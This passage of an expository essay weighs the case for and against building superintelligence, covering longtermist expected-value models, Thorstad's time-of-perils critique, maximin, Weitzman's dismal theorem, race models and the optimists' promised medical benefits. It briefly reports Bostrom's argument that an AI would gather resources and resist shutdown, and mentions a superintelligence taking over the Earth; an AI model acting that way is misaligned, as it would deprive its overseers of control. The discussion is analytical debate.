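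The person-affecting view changes the conclusion much more. Bostrom estimates that sudden extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He considers this loss roughly comparable to the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view extinction is a very important concern but doesn't outweigh everything else. If technology might also let people alive today live far longer, they have a reason to want it soon. Bostrom weighs that possible benefit against the risk of extinction in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

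Bostrom's argument is therefore strong only for people who already give great weight to future generations. It became one of the main arguments for longtermism, which Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to rely on.

### Thorstad's objection

The figure of ten million years also depends on the assumption that if humanity survives this danger, it will last for about a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward* (2023), which further develops a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that he had already extended in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He accepts that future people count and that people should maximise expected value, so his objection works even on Bostrom's own moral assumptions.

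In the simplest version of the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Let A be the value of the future if humanity survives the present century. It consists of this century's value plus a 1 − r chance of surviving the next century, at which point humanity is in the same position again:

A = v + (1 − r) × A, so A = v / r.

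Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × A = f × r × v / r = f × v.

The size of the risk doesn't affect the gain from halving it. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and the future it saves is worth five centuries, so the expected gain is half a century's worth of value. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but the future it saves is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk entirely can't gain more than one century's worth, because the dangers of later centuries remain.

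The pessimist's gain is even smaller when the reduction in risk is measured in percentage points. Taking one point off a 20% risk gains 1% of five centuries, or five years, compared with Bostrom's answer of ten million years. If the danger lasts forever, a high estimate of it also means that humanity has little future to save, which counts against the usual assumption that a greater danger is more important to reduce.

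Thorstad shows that this conclusion holds under some more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time that has passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains the equivalent of half a century at today's value. If the value grows with the square of that time, the gain is 4.5 centuries. Reducing the risk in every future century by a tenth gains only five-ninths of a century.

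The conclusion fails if value jumps suddenly, though. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that a civilisation using a reasonable share of the sun's energy might be more than a billion times as valuable per century as ours. If ours became a billion times as valuable from the next century onwards, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would gain about 80 million centuries' worth of today's value, even if the risk stayed at 20% for ever. Thorstad's result therefore requires fairly slow growth as well as persistent risk. Slow growth is a reasonable assumption for a human population on one planet, but much less safe if superintelligence arrives and does what its builders hope.

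Even in the simplest model, the gain can be large by ordinary standards. Gowers's cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk, which in this model gains a hundredth of a century, or one year. With ten billion people alive at a time, that is ten billion years of life. By comparison, Gowers's 8.2 million expected lives come to about 330 million years if each person would have lived another 40. Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk could be quite valuable and disputes only that its value is astronomical.

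### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations discover technologies that could destroy them, and that those that learn to control these technologies pass safely through a "time of perils". On this hypothesis, the risk to humanity is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive this period.

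Suppose that the perils last for N centuries, counting this one, and that S is the value of the safe future afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is never worth more than one century. In the second part, f × r is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. The table shows how many centuries' worth of value we gain by cutting this century's risk by one-tenth, if the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

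| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 for perils of two centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but its own formula gives 16.)

So the gain is large only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, and might do better to enjoy the time he has.

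The same formula gives Bostrom's ten million years if the perils end this century and the risk afterwards is about one in ten million per century. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at one in 10,000 per century, which is a thousand times higher. To reach the lower figure, people would have to remove nearly all of that natural risk as well as nearly all the risk they create.

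Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to bring the risk down that far. Thorstad replies that familiar improvements are too small. If a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about everyone on Earth, it would protect only twenty times as many people as before, and India or China would protect less than seven times as many. Others hope that settlements on other planets will protect us. These would help against asteroids, but a colony on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

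Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually push existential risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas engineered pathogens and misaligned AI come from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers of its own, since a system built to deflect asteroids could be used to send one towards the Earth. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but those who worry most about existential risk complain that they spend far too little.

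These objections don't show that the risk will stay high. Another commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that the risk must have been low for most of history, or humanity would not be here. If it is high now, it may stay high or fall again, and neither seems obviously more natural. The commenter asked whether someone who woke from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century would expect that world to be as dangerous as ours. They probably wouldn't, but as a reply noted, a person can wake up only in a world that has survived, so the example tells us little about how likely survival is.

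### Could safe AI end the perils?

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that many people worried about AI find most convincing. In this argument, AI is the largest danger of the period, but a superintelligence that does what people intend might end that danger by preventing pandemics and wars and stopping anyone from building a misaligned rival.

Bernard lists 18 premises that this argument may need. Some concern the danger now, for example that misaligned AI is easier to build than safe AI. Several concern what happens after people succeed:

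- The safe AI is powerful enough to deal with every other existential risk, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.
- It can stop misaligned systems that people build later.
- It stays safe indefinitely, through every new version of itself.
- Nobody who wants to misuse it ever gains control of it.

Bernard also includes premises about value, such as the claim that the lives of future people, animals and digital minds will be good on the whole. To show how quickly doubts add up, he supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 0.0004%, and if each has a 75% chance, it is about 0.6%. He warns against reading much into these numbers. The premises are related, since an AI that could prevent every pandemic could probably also stop a misaligned rival, and some may not be necessary.

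But even a small chance of a long, safe future leaves a lot of value in Bostrom's calculation. If there is a 0.6% chance of a safe future lasting a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is still worth about 60,000 years. With a 0.0004% chance, it is worth about 40. The argument for reducing the risk is therefore still very strong for someone who thinks the time of perils fairly plausible. Someone who thinks it nearly impossible has only a modest argument, or has to let a tiny probability of an enormous gain decide the matter, which decision theorists call fanaticism.

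Keeping the risk near one in ten million per century for a billion years also raises a moral problem, because it might require a system that watches everyone and that nobody can remove. Bernard asks how much freedom people would have to give up for this protection, and when the trade would become unacceptable. Such a system could come close to the unrecoverable dystopia that concerned people want to avoid.

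### Maximin

Each calculation so far requires a probability, or at least a change in one. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for situations where nobody can estimate either. Under the weakest versions, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing about serious harm. Governments agreed to roughly this about the environment at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and hardly anyone objects to it. The strongest versions would forbid a technology until its makers prove that it is safe.

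The most precise version of the argument from precaution is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of building superintelligence is extinction, and the worst outcome of not building it is that life goes on with today's diseases and wars, maximin rules out building it, even if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion.

Maximin is absurd as a rule for everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash, so under maximin he would have to choose the bad job. Defenders of maximin therefore recommend it only under special conditions.

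The philosopher John Rawls set out three conditions for using maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he applied it to choosing the basic principles of a society. The people choosing must have good reason to distrust any probability estimates. They must care very little about what they could gain above the minimum the cautious option guarantees. And the other options must have outcomes they could hardly accept.

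In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental threats such as climate change, and added that only realistic outcomes should count. Otherwise, a person could block any project by inventing a catastrophe for it. Deciding which outcomes are realistic takes some judgment about probability, but much less than a numerical estimate would.

Superintelligence meets some of these conditions. Extinction is plainly unacceptable. The probabilities are unreliable; Hubinger, for example, gave no calculation for his figure of more than 10%. The three camps disagree about whether extinction from AI is a realistic outcome, though the many AI researchers who signed the 2023 statement evidently think it is.

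It is much harder to say that people care little about the possible gains. A healthy and comfortable person might be content with life as it is, but someone with a fatal disease that AI could help cure has a great deal to gain. Rawls's condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, but for that patient it means an early death.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also stresses the downsides of caution. In a 2020 article, *Maximin*, he argues that regulators who followed the maximin rule would usually make people worse off. He thinks the rule can make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities and one option has a catastrophic worst case, but it is much harder to defend if avoiding that case is very expensive or means giving up very large benefits. He adds that new technologies sometimes offer "miracles", the mirror image of worst cases, which have a small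 or unknown chance of enormous benefits. His reasoning supports safety testing for AI more easily than it supports a permanent ban.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman tried to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can itself recommend extreme caution. His result, which he called the "dismal theorem", concerns how much people today should be willing to give up for one more guaranteed dollar in an uncertain future.

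1. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. Economists often take its value to be proportional to 1/cᵑ, where c is what people consume and η measures how much they dislike risk. If η is 2, halving everyone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable.
2. To find what the future dollar is worth on average, multiply its value in each possible future by the probability of that future, and add up the results.
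3. If each further halving of consumption is ten times less likely than the one before, the terms shrink, because each is 4/10 of the last. The total is finite. If each further halving is only half as likely, every term is twice the last and the total is infinite.
4. People have little data about catastrophes, so they must estimate how widely outcomes are spread as well as where they are centred. This turns the familiar bell curve into one with "fat tails", in which the probability of extreme losses falls away slowly.

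Formally, let consumption be e⁻ᴸ, where L is the size of the loss on a logarithmic scale, and let g(L) be the probability density of L. The average value of the dollar is proportional to the integral of eᵑᴸ × g(L), which is infinite if g(L) shrinks no faster than e⁻ᵑᴸ for large losses. In Weitzman's model, g(L) shrinks only like a power of L. If that power is 10, a loss of 11 halvings is about 2.6 times less likely than a loss of 10, but a loss of 101 halvings is only about 1.1 times less likely than a loss of 100. Whatever the power is, the value of a dollar, which rises fourfold with each halving, eventually grows faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite.

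Taken literally, Weitzman's result implies that people should give up almost everything they have for a little more security, but he did not read it that way. He set a minimum level of consumption, based on the value of a statistical life, and proved that the average value of an extra unit of guaranteed future consumption rises without limit as the value of a statistical life does. In practice, he argued, how much to give up for security depends heavily on how bad the worst case can be, which is what economists know least about.

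William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special circumstances, when the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero and the tails are fat enough. If either condition fails, ordinary analysis works again. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange found a different problem. Only the first guaranteed dollar has infinite value, because it keeps people from having nothing. Once people have set aside some money for the worst case, the next dollar has a finite value, so the best amount to save is finite too.

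The theorem fits AI less well than it may seem to. Weitzman's total becomes infinite because things can always get worse, but extinction limits how much people alive today can lose. Each of them would lose the rest of their life, which Jones values at a large but finite sum. An infinite loss from AI would require counting an unlimited number of future people or some fate much worse than death, and the argument would then depend on those additions rather than on fat tails. Weitzman's more modest lesson does apply. If nobody has data on what superintelligence does to civilisations, an analysis that leaves out the worst cases will probably give the wrong answer.

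### Caution on both sides

Maximin and the dismal theorem seem to favour holding back, but this may be only because the comparison includes a worst case for just one of the options. Sunstein has long argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because acting and not acting both carry risks, so the principle forbids both.

Forgoing AI could also end in catastrophe. An engineered pandemic might kill everyone because nobody had the AI tools to design a vaccine in time. Bernard quotes one writer who expects that if humanity never gets AI, it will most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If this is a realistic outcome, extinction is the worst case of both options, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Weitzman's theorem doesn't help either if both futures have fat enough tails, because the expected loss is then infinite in both and comparing them is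 meaningless.

Breaking the tie requires asking which catastrophe is more likely. Ord, for example, puts the risk over the next century at 10% from AI and one in six from all causes, which leaves about 7% for everything else. Suppose building superintelligence carries the 10% risk only once, and a safe one would then remove all the other risks. Never building it would mean facing the 7% risk every century, which would make it the more dangerous choice after about 150 years.

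The same figures still support a short delay. Ten years without superintelligence would expose humanity to an additional risk of about 0.7% from other causes, so waiting would be safer overall if it lowered AI risk from 10% to 9%. The objection is much stronger against giving up AI for good, which few concerned people want, than against building it later.

### Is waiting easier to undo?

People who favour precaution can therefore argue that a society that waits too long can still build superintelligence later, but may not get another chance if it builds it too early. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalised this idea in 1974. They showed that postponing an irreversible project, such as flooding a valley for a dam, can be worthwhile if people will learn more about its effects in the meantime.

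Suppose that superintelligence has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −500, and that never building it is worth 0. Building it now is worth 40 on average (90 − 50), which is better than never building it. Now suppose that waiting ten years would reduce the benefits by a tenth but would let people learn whether the system is safe. They would then build it only if it was, and the average would be 81 (90% × 90). If they learned nothing by waiting, they would face the same gamble with smaller benefits, and the average would be 31 (81 − 50). Waiting is better than building now if the chance of learning the answer is above 18%.

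The case for delay therefore depends on what researchers would learn in the meantime. If they would probably learn to tell safe systems from dangerous ones, a delay may be worthwhile even for someone who expects AI to go well. If they would learn nothing without building more powerful systems, a delay only postpones the danger.

Waiting is not fully reversible either. People who die during the delay cannot be brought back, which matters greatly on a person-affecting view. The institutions that enforce a delay could also outlast the reason for it, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government. Anyone who argues for delay on grounds of irreversibility therefore has to favour delays that people can end.

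Competition creates another problem, because a developer that waits may simply lose to one that doesn't. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner gets nearly everything and a catastrophe would ruin both sides. In a much simplified version, a developer that deploys first has a 1 − p chance of winning a prize V and a p chance of causing a catastrophe that costs it D. If it waits, its rival deploys with the same chance of catastrophe, and it gets no prize:

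- Deploy: (1 − p) × V − p × D
- Wait: −p × D

The difference is (1 − p) × V, which doesn't contain D. The catastrophe gives neither developer a reason to hold back, however terrible it would be, because each expects to face it anyway. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the period before a race begins, in which both sides can agree to hold back if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first.

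The result changes if the developers are not equally careful. If one developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is p₁ and its rival's is p₂, the first developer's reason to deploy increases by (p₂ − p₁) × D. A developer that thinks it is more dangerous than its rival has a reason to wait that grows with the size of the catastrophe. A developer that thinks it is safer has a reason to hurry, as Coxon says people at Anthropic believe. If both think they are safer, a greater fear of catastrophe makes both go faster.

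## The optimists' case: what advanced AI could bring and what delay would cost

Optimists argue that the benefits of advanced AI are enormous, and that if cures are delayed, many people now alive will die before receiving them. People who favour waiting for safer AI usually assume instead that a delay of a few years would lose little. Optimists disagree about how dangerous AI is. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI accept that it could go badly wrong and want to manage the risk while they build it, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone is superstition.

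### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the most detailed account of the benefits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

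In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty identifies the main medical promises as prevention and treatment for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers. Amodei also expects cures for most mental illness. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the 20th century, and he thinks AI could double it again, to about 150. People might then reach "escape velocity", with medicine advancing so quickly that most people now alive could live as long as they wanted. In the passage that Coombes quotes in *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, Amodei adds that there is no guarantee biology allows this.

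His argument for such rapid progress goes as follows:

1. A few major discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are new tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent is what limits them.
3. Many discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
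4. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.
5. Millions of AI researchers could therefore make them at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

Amodei rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century of biology into one year, because cells grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

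Amodei's weakest prediction is that the human lifespan will double. Life expectancy rose mainly because far fewer people died young, while the greatest age anyone reaches has hardly changed. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record. Amodei answers that long trends often continue even when their causes change. But the maximum human lifespan, which would have to rise for most people to reach 150, has shown no such trend.

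Outside medicine he is less confident. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched only rich countries. His "dream scenario" is for poor countries to grow by 20% a year. At that rate, an income of $2,000 would rise about sixfold in ten years, close to China's present level, and reach $75,000 in twenty. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, since it would also improve dictators' propaganda and surveillance.

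### Other visions of abundance

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do tasks in the real world in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could then have almost anything else.

He expects advances in AI to speed up further advances. If AI lets researchers do ten years' work in one, they will build the next AI sooner. If robots can mine, drive lorries and run factories, the first million can build many more robots and the data centres AI needs. The cost of intelligence should then fall towards the cost of electricity.

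Altman does not mention extinction in the post, but he says that people must solve the alignment problem and should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. He dates many of the benefits but gives no date for solving alignment. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default outcome is clearly not fine. Altman has remained confident. Fortune (2026) quoted him in July as saying he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in over a decade.

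The futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, according to Fortune. Kurzweil reasoned that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps people build the next. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to repair the body and keep people from ageing. He also devoted a chapter to the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and argued that people should build defences against these dangers instead of giving up the technologies.

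In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would still make life worth living if humanity had survived the arrival of superintelligence, governed itself well, and had technology that could do almost anything physics allows. He does not forecast that this will happen. Bostrom has written about existential risk for more than twenty years, but he sets it aside here to examine whether such a future would be as good as people hope.

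### Amodei changes his mind about speed

Amodei has always acknowledged the danger too. In 2024 he described the risks as the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future. But he also wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI by "scaling quickly" and keeping advanced chips from their adversaries.

In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, it covers misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power, lost jobs and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Amodei still insisted on developing more capable systems, and he ended the essay with "We have no time to lose."

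Bostrom argues that almost any final goal would lead an AI system to gather resources and resist shutdown. Amodei replies that people who build AI every day know how often such neat theories turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom criticises this reply, saying that if that experience gives Amodei a reason to expect a good outcome, he should explain the reason to everyone.

Someone can expect AI to cure most diseases and still want it to arrive more slowly. By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to control its speed, and he titled his next essay on the subject *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

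### Andreessen's case that the danger is imaginary

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) promises every child an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. Andreessen co-founded a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He expects faster economic growth and fewer deaths in war, and thinks people could take on challenges from "curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". He gives no dates. He argues that human intelligence has improved almost everything people do, so adding machine intelligence will improve it further, and that competition will spread the benefits.

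He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but AI is code that people write, own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complains that those who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis.

A system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal, though. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it reliably checkmates its opponents. People who worry about misaligned AI fear that a much more capable program could pursue the wrong goal just as reliably. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he lists its benefits but as mere code when he discusses its dangers.

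Andreessen does accept two dangers in his a16z essay. He expects criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to use AI to do harm, and he wants police and armed forces to use AI against them. He also fears that China will win global dominance in AI and spread authoritarian control worldwide, so he urges the West to build as fast as it can. If that control became permanent, it would be an unrecoverable dystopia, so Andreessen is warning about something close to one form of existential catastrophe even though he rejects another.

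### The deaths that delay would cost

Four months later, Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI would be morally wrong because of the benefits lost. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". In the passage, reproduced by TechRadar, he says AI could fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

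About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks superintelligence could find treatments that restore old people to youthful health. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will eventually die of the disease without it. He then calculates how much risk of extinction people now alive should accept for the chance of much longer lives.

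At 170,000 deaths a day, about 5.1 million people die in a 30-day month. A month's delay would cost that many lives only if the cures prevented every death, reached everyone and were certain to come. Suppose instead that they would prevent two-thirds of deaths, which is roughly the share due to ageing, that they would reach half the world, and that superintelligence has a 50% chance of producing them. The expected cost of a month's delay is then

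5,100,000 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 850,000 deaths.

These figures are invented, but even after such large reductions, the death toll from delay is comparable to that of a major war. It also equals the expected deaths from a 0.01% risk of extinction. So even if delay led to far fewer deaths than Andreessen's language suggests, they could still be reason enough to reject a delay that did nothing for safety.

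If cures take ten years to develop after superintelligence arrives, a one-month delay would mostly kill people who would otherwise have received a cure just in time, ten years from now. Today's dying patients would not receive the cures in either case. Slow medical progress therefore doesn't make delay harmless, because each cure would still arrive a month later.

Delay is harmless if something else is holding up the cures. Suppose hospitals will need until 2045 to finish the necessary trials, whether superintelligence arrives in 2032 or 2033. Waiting until 2033 then causes no extra deaths. The same is true of deaths that people could already prevent. About 13,000 children under five die every day, many from diseases such as malaria and pneumonia that doctors know how to treat. Saving these children depends more on money, clinics and medicines than on new discoveries.

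The argument also works only if the cures require the kind of AI that people want to delay. A critic of the manifesto, writing in Fortune (2023), asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and why Andreessen didn't count the lives that AI might end. Governments could restrict general-purpose superintelligence while encouraging systems that only design drugs. How much of the benefit this would preserve depends on how much such narrow systems can do. Amodei expects the big gains to come from AI that does nearly everything biologists do, including planning experiments and inventing new methods. A system that general may be hard to separate from the dangerous kind.

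### What AI has achieved so far

Amodei's five to ten years start only when powerful AI exists, so the state of medicine in 2026 can't refute his prediction, but recent results can show whether his mechanism works. His best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Independent judges confirmed its accuracy in a 2020 blind test on proteins whose shapes nobody had yet published.

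The evidence that AI produces better medicines is thinner. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company's AI had helped choose both the drug's target and the molecule. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose had gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo had lost an average of 20. Independent reviewers checked the paper, but the company ran the trial, and results from groups this small can easily be misleading. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to a candidate drug. By 2025, testing in humans had taken about three more years, and larger trials were still to come.

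Mathematicians can check a claim much faster. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he didn't know about. But in January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved another Erdős problem more or less on its own, and that the solution was new as far as anyone knew. This was early support for Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026.

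Altman also wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI. Such reports are weak evidence. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since, so the trial is a poor guide to their effect today, but it is a good reason to ask for measurements before accepting people's estimates of their own productivity.

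### Could trials and institutions keep up?

The most common objection to Amodei's timetable, which rentosertib illustrates, is that faster discovery doesn't shorten trials. Suppose a treatment takes ten years, five for discovery and five for trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, the treatment still takes five and a half years. Companies could get ten times as many treatments by running ten times as many projects at once, but they would need more laboratories and patients, and the first treatment would arrive no sooner.

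Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need many patients to tell such a weak effect from chance. If a drug works half as well, a trial needs about four times as many people to detect its effect. Very effective treatments get through trials faster. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines against Covid about nine months into the pandemic, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. He expects AI-designed treatments to need about a year each.

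This is a good reply for infections and some cancers, where doctors can quickly see whether a treatment works, but a much weaker one for ageing. Proving that a drug lets people live to 150 would take many decades, unless researchers find signs in the body that reliably predict lifespan. Amodei himself notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years without knowing it. The largest promised benefit would then be the hardest to confirm, and people would be taking the treatment partly on trust for a long time.

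### Who would get the cures?

A medical treatment saves only the people who receive it. From 1996, drug combinations made HIV treatable in rich countries, but they cost more than $10,000 per patient each year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350. Most Africans who needed the drugs still had to wait years for them, and millions died.

In his a16z essay, Andreessen argues that greed solves this problem because sellers make the most money by reaching the largest market, which is why cars, phones and computers began as luxuries and then spread to ordinary people. The price of HIV drugs fell to about a thirtieth of its original level, which partly supports him. But campaigners and generic manufacturers helped lower the price, along with the companies that held the patents, and patients still need a working clinic even when the drugs are cheap.

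Amodei wants AI companies and rich governments to make sure that poor countries benefit from AI, because he doesn't expect markets to do so on their own. He names corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments as obstacles that intelligence alone may not remove. He is optimistic that the medical advances will spread quickly, but he expects poorer countries to remain behind for at least the first few years.

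### What would people do all day?

If AI can do every job better than people can, many people may lose their sense of purpose. Amodei replies that hardly anyone is the world's best at something, and few people mind. He enjoys swimming, playing video games and cycling up mountains, even though he earns no money from them and others do them better. Altman says that people care far more about other people than about machines. He imagines that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, although the people who do them find them important.

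In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers whether advanced technology might make effort pointless in leisure as well as at work. People exercise partly to stay healthy, but a pill might do that better. A machine might also comfort and teach children better than their parents could. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and rich experience would remain, and that people could set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golf rules out carrying the ball to the hole. Traditions and friendships would also give people things to do that no person or machine could do for them, such as keeping a promise to a friend.

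These replies show that a life without useful work could be good, but not that most people would enjoy it. Haggstrom suspects that most readers will find Bostrom's scenarios repellent. People who dislike the prospect don't have to choose cancer and poverty instead, because society could accept the cures and still keep some work for humans.

Amodei finds income a harder question. He expects people to remain useful for a while by doing the parts of each job that AI can't, but eventually AI may become so cheap and capable that most people can't earn a living. Governments might pay everyone a basic income, though he suspects this would be only a small part of the answer. People who depended on it would also have little bargaining power, because they could no longer threaten to stop working.

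### Whose utopia?

Altman and Amodei both worry about concentrated power, but their plans could add to it. Amodei's coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the dominance they had at the end of the Cold War. If one of those democracies later became authoritarian, its rulers would inherit the same weapons and surveillance. Andreessen trusts competition to keep power from concentrating. Competition may give everyone access to a product, but it doesn't stop a company or government from keeping its most capable system for itself.

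Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the very aim of building artificial general intelligence. Their 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle traces the race to build it to related ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies grew partly out of 20th-century eugenics, and that a small, wealthy group is pursuing its own idea of utopia while harming others, such as badly paid workers who label data. They want developers to build systems for specific tasks that engineers can define and test.

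One reply is that the history of an idea doesn't determine whether it is good. Many people who have never heard of transhumanism want a cure for cancer, and Amodei thinks his vision follows from widely shared beliefs, such as the belief that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases. He concedes that it also contains values and political choices that not everyone will accept. But a person can want a cure for cancer without accepting the risks of developing the AI that might produce it.

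Haggstrom, who cares deeply about future generations and fears extinction, raises this point from the opposite position. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks that at least a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

A vote would still leave some people subject to a decision they rejected. If the majority chose to wait, a dying patient who would gladly take the risk would lose a chance of survival. People who opposed building advanced AI would face the same danger as everyone else if the majority chose to build it.

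## The sceptics' case: the danger is negligible or its probability unknowable

If AI poses no real danger to humanity, nobody has to weigh its benefits against the risk of extinction. Some sceptics argue that none of the proposed ways for AI to kill everyone would work. Others say that nobody can put a meaningful probability on extinction, or that worrying about it does more harm than good.

### Would a machine want to survive?

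Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people fear AI because they imagine it has human instincts. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, and gave social animals such as apes a drive to dominate one another. AI has no such history, so it will have these drives only if its makers build them in.

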